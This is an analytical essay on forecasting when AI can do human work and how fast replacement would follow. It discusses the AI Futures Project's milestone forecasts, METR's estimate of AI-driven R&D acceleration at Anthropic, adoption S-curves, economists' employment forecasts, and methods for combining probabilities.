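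Kokotajlo's model gives a much later date with data from another survey. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had multiplied the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The gain (the multiplier minus one) doubled about every seven months in the first year, but would take about 20 months to double at the pace they forecast for the second. With a 20-month doubling time, the model puts AC in late 2033. The value of someone's work isn't the same as coding speed, and METR doubts the size of the reported gains. Still, these respondents evidently don't expect the steady exponential growth that the model assumes.

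### Three forecasters, one model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead combined the uplift method with two others, based on task horizons and on AI companies' revenue. Each author weighted the methods himself and then adjusted the result for anything he thought the model had missed. Their forecasts for AC in August 2026, on the condition that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
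|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other, but the late dates are 40 years apart. All three gave AC at least a 10% chance of arriving by the end of June 2027. They disagreed about how likely some obstacle is to delay AC for decades, and that likelihood can't be inferred from trends of the past few years.

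Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates. The methods use different data, but they share much of the same model, and their inputs were chosen by the same people, who already had views about the date. Similar dates from teams that hadn't seen each other's work would be better evidence.

### How the dates have moved

The project has published enough versions to show why its dates change. The year in the title *AI 2027* was never its writers' shared median for an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by publication and that his co-authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo thought it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading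 the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they considered plausible.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with less speed-up from partly automated research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in task horizons, better coding agents |
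| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and evidence |

The December dates were later than those from the original model mainly because the forecasters had rebuilt it, not because AI had suddenly slowed down. They had decided that automating only part of research with AI speeds up the rest less than they had assumed. This is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows that choices about the model's structure can move the date by years while the evidence stays much the same.

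The April revision was based on both evidence and judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that newer models had kept to the fast trend in task horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon that AC requires, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend, that lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the change came from his new opinion about the horizon AC requires.

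The project's grading of *AI 2027* against events raises a similar issue. The project first estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it raised the estimate to 70–90%. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift, which drives the rest of the scenario, was only 17% of what had been predicted. A member of the project replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the objection was sound, because a scenario about AI accelerating AI research can be right about revenue and still be wrong about the acceleration. Outsiders had little evidence about the acceleration until the autumn of 2026.

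### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on work that METR staff did at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of code output and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

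The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

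METR then estimated how much of this acceleration was due to AI. It is confident that Anthropic had not started scaling up its training compute faster, which rules out one other explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

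Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats this as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), one employee's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

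The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's older models understated how good they were, which would distort the comparison. For example, if scores now rise by 28 points a year, that is 1.9 times as fast as an earlier pace of 15 points, but only 1.4 times as fast as a pace of 20. METR's other possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

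METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on other work may be slower, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. But METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates rose further in the last months and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models became. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its final view.

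### The forecast of November 2026

Five days later the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its past rate, roughly as METR's figures imply (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.7). They now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given SAR only a 50% chance before 2029.

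Accelerating overall progress by 1.7x takes more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If progress grows with the square root of both labour and computing power, AI would have to multiply labour by 2.9 to speed up progress by 1.7x. By this measure, reality is judged to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A few months earlier, AI's effect on the pace of research had seemed to be the scenario's weakest prediction.

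They checked the new date with several simple extrapolations and with their full model:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
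| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating | 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company over about one year. If Anthropic had an exceptional year for reasons unrelated to AI, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. The simple extrapolations also mostly leave out the further speed-up from automation, and this omission would make their dates too late.

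The February 2027 date in the last row has a different problem because the model behind it may be missing something. In August, the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November. The date comes from keeping the model and its range of inputs, discarding the simulations that didn't match that acceleration, and reading the date off the rest. This works if the model is right and the world is following one of its less likely paths. But if the model gave such a low probability because it leaves something out, the remaining simulations leave it out too. An investigation into the cause reached no strong conclusion. Also requiring the simulations to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2x in May gave a later date.

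Someone who believed the 4% should also have wondered whether METR's figure was too high. Suppose she thinks METR would be 20 times as likely to report what it did if the true acceleration is at least 1.7x as if it is lower. Her odds rise from 4:96 to 80:96, a probability of about 45%, so she would still think the true figure is slightly more likely than not to be below 1.7x. But the 4% covered only the uncertainty built into the model, and a forecaster who suspected the model itself could reasonably have started with a much higher probability.

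METR's report surprised others too. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher whose estimates the project uses, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and thinks that anyone who revised their views a lot because of the report had misread the earlier evidence.

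He also identifies where the forecast is most open to challenge. Anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise ran at the usual pace. A single jump would bring later milestones forward by a few months, whereas a lasting increase in pace would bring them forward further every year. Mowshowitz thinks the single-jump explanation is untenable once the unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't yet test those models. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions.

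### An open method with closed evidence

The November forecast defines its events, gives probabilities, names its main condition and explains how it gets from the evidence to the dates. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's report, redacted most of the key evidence. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

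Stating the method is still useful because it lets readers see how much the forecast depends on evidence they can't check. If AI accounts for half of a 1.9x acceleration instead of 80%, the part due to AI falls from 1.7x to about 1.45x. If the true acceleration is 1.4x and AI accounts for 80% of it, that part is about 1.3x, which is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected and would hardly justify bringing SAR forward by a year or more. Readers can't find out which figures are right, so for them the forecast is conditional on METR having read the evidence correctly.

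She has some reason to trust METR, which is funded by donations and published a conclusion that its own staff had not expected. Full disclosure might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. But if specialists who have seen the data disagree, outsiders would learn a lot from seeing what they disagree about.

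An earlier document shows that a public summary can differ from the evidence behind it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic's benchmark for a dramatic acceleration was a factor of two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

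Some of the secret information will become public anyway. If Anthropic releases the models behind the estimate, anyone can run public benchmarks on them and recalculate how fast the scores have risen. The company has also promised its own analysis. The 80% share will be much harder to verify, even if Anthropic publishes every document, because it depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody observed.

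### What the chain leaves out

The largest omission is physical work. An AI could pass every milestone up to TED-AI without being able to repair a roof or lift a patient, and the chain has no stage for developing robots with the necessary skill or building enough of them. TED-AI might shorten the time this takes by designing better robots quickly, but a forecaster still has to estimate that time separately.

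Milestone-based forecasts include the gap between SAR and TED-AI, but there is little evidence for how long it would last. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader ones. An AI that excels at AI research can test many of its ideas on a computer within days. But to become a better head teacher or divorce lawyer, it may need to see how decisions turn out over years, and faster research wouldn't shorten that wait.

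AI therefore could not replace all human workers before TED-AI arrives. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and in that case robots have a 10% chance of being able to do all physical work by then, the chance that AI could do all human work before 2028 is at most 5%.

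## How long would replacement take once AI can do the work?

Forecasts based on surveys, trends and milestone models mostly estimate when AI will be able to do the work. To forecast replacement, we also need to estimate the adoption lag, the time between AI being able to do a job and employers using it for that job. Even Tao Lin, who expects superhuman AI soon, thinks this lag will be long. It depends mostly on firms, laws and factories, and AI benchmarks provide very little information about these.

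### Why a capable AI may not get the job

Employers care about the cost of finished, reliable work. Suppose a clerk's time on a task costs $50. An AI attempt costs $5, checking it takes $15 of a person's time, and one attempt in five fails, so the clerk has to do the task. The average cost with AI is 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 50 = $30, and the firm switches. If checking takes $40 of someone's time, the average cost is $55, and the clerk keeps the work. Even if the AI were free, the average cost would be $50, the same as using the clerk alone. Cheaper chips therefore do little to speed up replacement in jobs where checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it.

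Firms also have to reorganise. They have to convert records into a form AI can use, decide who may approve what, and redesign jobs that are only partly automated. They can do this without dismissing many people. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that small US firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. A firm that loses 10% of its staff each year and replaces none of them would take about six and a half years to halve its workforce and about 22 years to shrink it by 90%.

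Liability and licensing can delay replacement even when it would save money. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign a diagnosis, a hospital needs the doctor however good its AI is. Tawil expects human verification to matter most in medicine, law and finance, where mistakes can have serious consequences. But he points out that top US lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so clients have a strong incentive to press for change. Legal obstacles are hard to forecast from past trends, because a legislature can remove one suddenly or keep it indefinitely.

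Replacing workers who do physical work would require building robots. If the world needed a billion of them, and factories made a million in the first year and doubled their output every year, building them all would take ten years. If output grew by 40% a year, it would take about 18 years. Both figures ignore robots that wear out.

Finally, some customers want a person to do the work. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small firms said they had gained customers who specifically wanted this. Unlike the other obstacles, which may only delay replacement, this preference could last indefinitely.

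### The S-curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users hold out. The simplest formula for this S-curve is the logistic one. If *p* is the share of users who have adopted, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow at a constant rate *r*, so they multiply by e^*r* each year. At 10% adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. Since ln 81 ≈ 4.4,

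time from 10% to 90% = 4.4/*r*.

That comes to 22 years if *r* is 0.2 and about 9 years if *r* is 0.5. Getting from 90% to 99% adds 2.4/*r*, which is about 12 years at the slower rate and five at the faster one. Adoption never reaches 100% on a logistic curve, so a forecaster who wants a date for the replacement of *all* workers has to choose a threshold such as 99% or explain why the last holdouts would adopt AI.

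Electrification is the usual historical example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. According to economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. Going from 5% to 50% in 20 years means *r* was about 0.15, so going from 10% to 90% would take about 30 years.

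The motors worked well long before 1920, and the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. This usually required a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

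### How fast firms are adopting AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The odds of a firm using AI rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in those ten and a half months, so *r* was about 0.5, more than three times the rate for factory motors. If *r* stayed at that level, 90% of US firms would be using AI by about the middle of 2033.

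The OECD expects AI adoption to grow more slowly across its member countries. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the OECD's latest outlook, says that 20.3% of firms used AI in 2025 and that the OECD projects about 45% by 2030 if governments do no more to support adoption. These figures imply an *r* of 0.23, at which adoption would take 19 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

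Survey estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question. Willison (2026) charted the data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, while about 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Joining the two series would show a surge in adoption that never happened. In October 2026, an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share of firms answering "do not know" jumped from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The adoption figure for the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0%,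 is therefore not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

Counting firms also gives small and large employers equal weight. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites higher adoption rates of 55.9% among US businesses whose payments the finance company Ramp can see, and nearly nine in ten among organisations in a McKinsey survey. Neither sample is representative of firms in general, and a Ramp customer counts as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month.

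These figures measure any use of AI, not replacement, so a firm counts as a user even if its owner only drafted one email with it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms that had been through the bank's training programme. It found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 84% reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some.

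Adoption therefore follows at least two S-curves, one for trying AI and one for handing work over to it. Trying AI is well under way, but handing work over has barely begun, and nobody publishes a time series from which a forecaster could estimate its growth rate, *r*.

### Decades or years?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his 2025 paper with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". On the future of labour, he says everything will change "yet mostly stay the same". Tawil counts both men among "the patient", who think that AI's brittleness, its made-up facts and the effort of reorganising will slow firms down. The history of electrification supports this view, as do reports from executives who use AI but see no effect on jobs.

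Others think the comparison with electric motors is misleading. Someone had to manufacture, ship and wire in each motor, whereas a company that has trained an AI to do a job can run as many copies as it has chips for. Those copies could also do much of the deployment work, such as converting records, rewriting old software and answering staff questions. They can work around the clock, and a new firm can organize its work around them from the start. If such firms undercut their rivals, the established ones have to adapt or close, and the pace of adoption no longer depends on their managers' willingness.

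The evidence for this view comes mostly from how fast AI has improved and how fast people have taken it up. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work by November 2025, when only 18% of firms said they had adopted AI. Employees evidently don't wait for their employer to reorganise before they use it. But these workers still have their jobs, so their use of AI is only weak evidence of how fast employers would replace them.

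In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from "impacts arrive gradually" that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a good objection because fast and slow adoption S-curves can look alike early on, and today's adoption figures describe a tool that people have to supervise. Employers might treat an AI that needs no supervision quite differently.

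The two sides also disagree partly about when AI will be able to do the work. According to Tawil, the alarmed expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years, while the patient expect that to take longer than ten. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, takes Narayanan to mean a gradual path toward something like AGI over the next few decades. If that reading is right, his decades start now and include the time AI needs to become capable. Adding "decades" of diffusion to a late capability date may therefore count the same delay twice.

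For office work, the argument from copying seems strong enough to make a 30-year climb unlikely once an AI can do the whole job unsupervised. It is much weaker for nursing or plumbing, since robots can't be copied like software, and it has no bearing on licensing. Jobs also take time to disappear even after a technology has made them nearly pointless. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* notes that the number of US photographic process workers fell by half from 2010 to 2015. At that rate, an occupation would take almost 17 years to shrink by 90%.

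### What forecasters expect for employment

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave a probability for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030:

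- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The economists gave these 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% on average. They then forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

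| Economists' median forecast of labour force participation | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| All things considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Rapid scenario | 59.3% | 55.0% |

The US labor force participation rate was 62.6% in January 2025. Even if robots and AI outperform people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects more than half of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. The 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios in 2050 amounts to about 10 million jobs. Participation includes unemployed people who are looking for work, but the economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2030 in the rapid scenario.

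The study told respondents to count a capability only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do, so high running costs can't explain the small effect. The economists most often attributed modest growth to slow and uneven diffusion, citing electrification, cars and personal computers. Disagreement about how good AI will be explains little of the spread in forecasts. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2% of the variance lies between the scenarios. Most of it comes from disagreement about what the same AI would do to the economy.

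These forecasts have two weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey, and the rapid scenario stops at "most" tasks, so the forecasts don't cover AI that can do *all* of them. Pooling the economists' full distributions for the rapid scenario also gives a 14.3% chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050, a risk that the medians don't show.

Metaculus collects forecasts of employment directly. In mid-October 2026, its median forecasts for the change in US employment since 2025 were +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035. The official projection is growth of about 3% over a decade. Metaculus uses this as a baseline with little or no AI, so the forecasters attribute a difference of roughly seven points to AI. They also expect the working week to become nearly two hours shorter by 2035. If the working week is now 38 hours, the two changes together would cut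 total hours worked by about 9%.

### Capable AI and a small fall in jobs

Metaculus' median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, only three years before employment is forecast to be down by just 4%. Different people may have answered the two questions, and passing the first question's tests falls far short of being able to do every job. But a single forecaster could hold both views, or even more extreme versions of them, without contradiction.

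Suppose AI becomes able to do literally all human work in October 2032, and employers have handed over 1% of it by then. From there the odds grow at rate *r*:

| Growth rate *r* | Work handed over by October 2035 | Years until half | Years until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 23 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 17% | 4.6 | 9 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.3 | 4.6 |

If employers adopted AI at the rate US firms recently have, they would hand over only 4.3% of the work to AI by 2035, but almost all the work by 2051. Employment could fall by less than the share of work handed over, because cheaper products attract more customers and some displaced workers find new jobs. So a forecast that employment will fall 4% by 2035 is compatible both with human work almost disappearing by mid-century and with AI never getting that far.

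Someone who thinks copying makes AI spread at *r* = 2 can't accept both the Metaculus median and full capability in 2032. The 2035 employment figures will be a real test of their view. The forecasters are less certain than their median suggests. One of Metaculus' paid forecasters expects bottlenecks and new jobs to limit job losses in 2030, but expects AI to outweigh them by 2035. That forecaster predicts "mass unemployment" relative to a normal rate of about 4%. Another is "extremely uncertain" beyond five years, mainly about how governments will respond.

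### Might some work never go?

Economists have three main arguments that people will still have work when AI can do everything. The oldest is comparative advantage. For example, an AI might be able to translate 100 pages or tutor 10 pupils in an hour, while a person can translate one page or tutor one pupil. The AI is better at both, but it translates ten fewer pages for each pupil it tutors, while a person translates only one fewer. As long as there aren't enough chips to do everything, total output is highest if the AI translates and people tutor.

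People would therefore have something useful to do, but they might not be able to live on the pay. If an hour of AI costs $1, it tutors a pupil for 10 cents, and a school that cares only about results won't pay a person more than that. If chips are so scarce that the hour costs $500, a human tutor can charge up to $50. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while computing power stays expensive, and high prices would lead companies to build more of it. Below some wage, people would stop working, or minimum-wage laws would forbid employers to hire them. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

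The bottleneck argument is often named after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs ten steps and AI does nine of them, the product is worthless until a person does the tenth. When AI lets a firm take on ten times as many projects, that person becomes more valuable. The argument fails once AI can do the tenth step too. If a forecaster assumes that AI can do all work, the only bottlenecks left are those AI isn't allowed to remove, such as a required signature.

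The strongest argument that replacement would be slow even once AI can do all the work is that people will prefer humans in some jobs. Studies rate teaching as highly exposed to AI, but Metaculus forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. The economists in Karger's study expect care and service jobs to make up 57% of the labour force by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 52.5% in their overall forecast.

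Pay in such jobs would depend on how much AI raises total income. Suppose workers now receive 60 of every 100 units of income, and people in future spend only 10% of their income on services they insist a human provide. If AI makes total income ten times as large, the workers providing those services share 100 units, more than all workers receive today. If total income only doubles, they share 20. The preference for humans could also fade. People who grow up with AI tutors may not see why a tutor should be human, and a patient who would pay twice as much for a human nurse may refuse to pay fifty times as much. Tawil quotes the economist Daniel Susskind's worry that there "might not be enough demand" to employ everyone who wants a job.

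It is therefore quite possible that AI will one day be able to do every job while millions of people are still paid to work. Someone who thinks this more likely than not has no median date for the end of human employment, however early they expect AI to be able to do every job.

### From a capability date to a replacement date

A forecaster who has estimated when AI will be able to do the work must also specify what share of it AI has to take over to count as replacement, what share AI will already be doing at that date, and how fast that share will then grow. If AI becomes able to do all office work at the end of 2032, when it already does 10% of it, and *r* is between 0.3 and 0.8, reaching 99% takes another 6.8/*r* years, which puts it between mid-2041 and mid-2055. Physical work needs a separate calculation, starting from the number of robots and the growth of the factories that make them.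 If the forecaster also sees a 25% chance that laws or customers will permanently keep people in more than 1% of the work, the probability that AI ever takes over 99% can't exceed 75%.

The growth rate is the weakest of these inputs. Firms are fairly good at predicting their own use of AI over the next six months. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21% were, according to a government working paper reported by TechInformed. But starting to use AI is easier than running a company without people, which no large firm has yet done.

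The lag also depends on when AI becomes able to do all work, so a forecaster can't add the same number of years to every capability date. If AI reaches that point by 2030, it will arrive in firms that still have old software, few robots and laws written for human professionals, and the lag might be 20 years. If it gets there in 2060, firms will have had three more decades to reorganise around partial automation, and the lag might be five years. Replacement would then come in 2050 or 2065, so a 30-year disagreement about capability would shrink to a 15-year disagreement about replacement.

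## How can methods be combined and forecasts checked before the date?

Forecasters who use several methods usually get different answers. Suppose a trend extrapolation gives a 70% chance that AI will be able to do all office work by 2030, while a base rate gives 10%. The average of the two probabilities is 40%. Many forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives 34%.

### Averaging probabilities or log odds

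A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Averaging the logarithms of two odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Here √(7/3 × 1/9) ≈ 0.51, which is a probability of 0.51/1.51, or 34%.

The plain average is right for someone who thinks that one of the two methods is correct but has no idea which. Averaging log odds suits two people who have each weighed everything they know, when neither is simply right or wrong. Its theoretical advantage is that the result is the same whether people update on news before or after their forecasts are averaged. For example, if news is twice as likely if AI meets the 2030 date than if it doesn't, it doubles both people's odds and moves their probabilities from 70% and 10% to 82% and 18%. Averaging the log odds gives 50% whether the doubling comes before or after the averaging. Plain averaging gives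 50% if the doubling comes before and 57% if it comes after.

That objection doesn't apply to someone who averages because she thinks only one method can be correct. Good news should also increase her trust in the optimistic method, and once she adjusts the weights to match, she gets 57% in either order.

In two large comparisons on forecasting questions with known answers, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. But one extremely confident person can pull the log-odds average far from everyone else's forecasts. If one forecaster says 50% and another says one in a million, averaging log odds gives 0.1%, while averaging probabilities gives 25%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a reader who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust. Averaging probabilities gives her 5.5%, and averaging log odds gives 3.2%.

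Epoch AI combined forecasts in two ways in its review of AI timelines. Its staff averaged the probabilities from five models, weighting each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially accurate. They averaged the log odds of five judgment-based forecasts, including a survey and a forecasting platform. The combined probability of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 was 27% for the models and 57% for the judgment-based forecasts.

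Epoch AI published each staff member's weights, so readers can see how much the choice of weights changes the combined forecast. One staff member gave half the weight to Davidson's base rates and 42% to Cotra's biological anchors, which produces a combined probability of about 26% by 2050. Another gave the anchors 83%, which produces a probability of about 41%. Because the weights add up to 100%, the combined forecast doesn't account for the possibility that all five models are wrong.

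Neither kind of average makes sense for forecasts of different events. Averaging a probability for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with one for AI that can do office work gives a number that isn't the probability of either.

### When agreement counts

Suppose three forecasters each start from a 10% chance that AI will be able to do all office work by 2030. Each then finds evidence that is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false, which raises their odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. If they found three independent pieces of evidence, someone who knows all three should multiply the original odds by 27, which gives 75%. If they all found the same piece, she should stay at 25%. Any average of the three forecasts is 25%, which is too cautious when the evidence is independent.

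AI forecasts are usually closer to the second case. When the AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had guessed his inputs without working out the results. The project reports that its forecasters tried not to look at results beforehand, with one exception. This protects against adjusting the inputs to get a desired date, but a person who expects fast progress may still choose optimistic inputs for all three methods.

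Kokotajlo then added a fourth method, grading the scenario *AI 2027* against actual events, which Lifland also regards as a way to forecast. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Kokotajlo found the agreement with his other methods interesting, but he had helped write the scenario, so it reflects many of the same beliefs as they do. He moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it, which seems about right.

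Shared assumptions can extend beyond one team. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. Chipmakers treated Moore's law, originally an observation about the pace of progress in chips, as a schedule they had to keep. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could similarly attract money that brings it closer, or prompt a government to slow it down.

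A practical test is to look for a single mistake that would move all the dates. For the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that could be an error in METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their new dates.

### Stated weights and private judgment

In their August forecast, Lifland and colleagues gave the most weight to coding uplift, although they conceded that task horizons are easier to measure.

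Each forecaster then adjusted the model's answer. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. He also reduced its figure for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same with an earlier model, choosing a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

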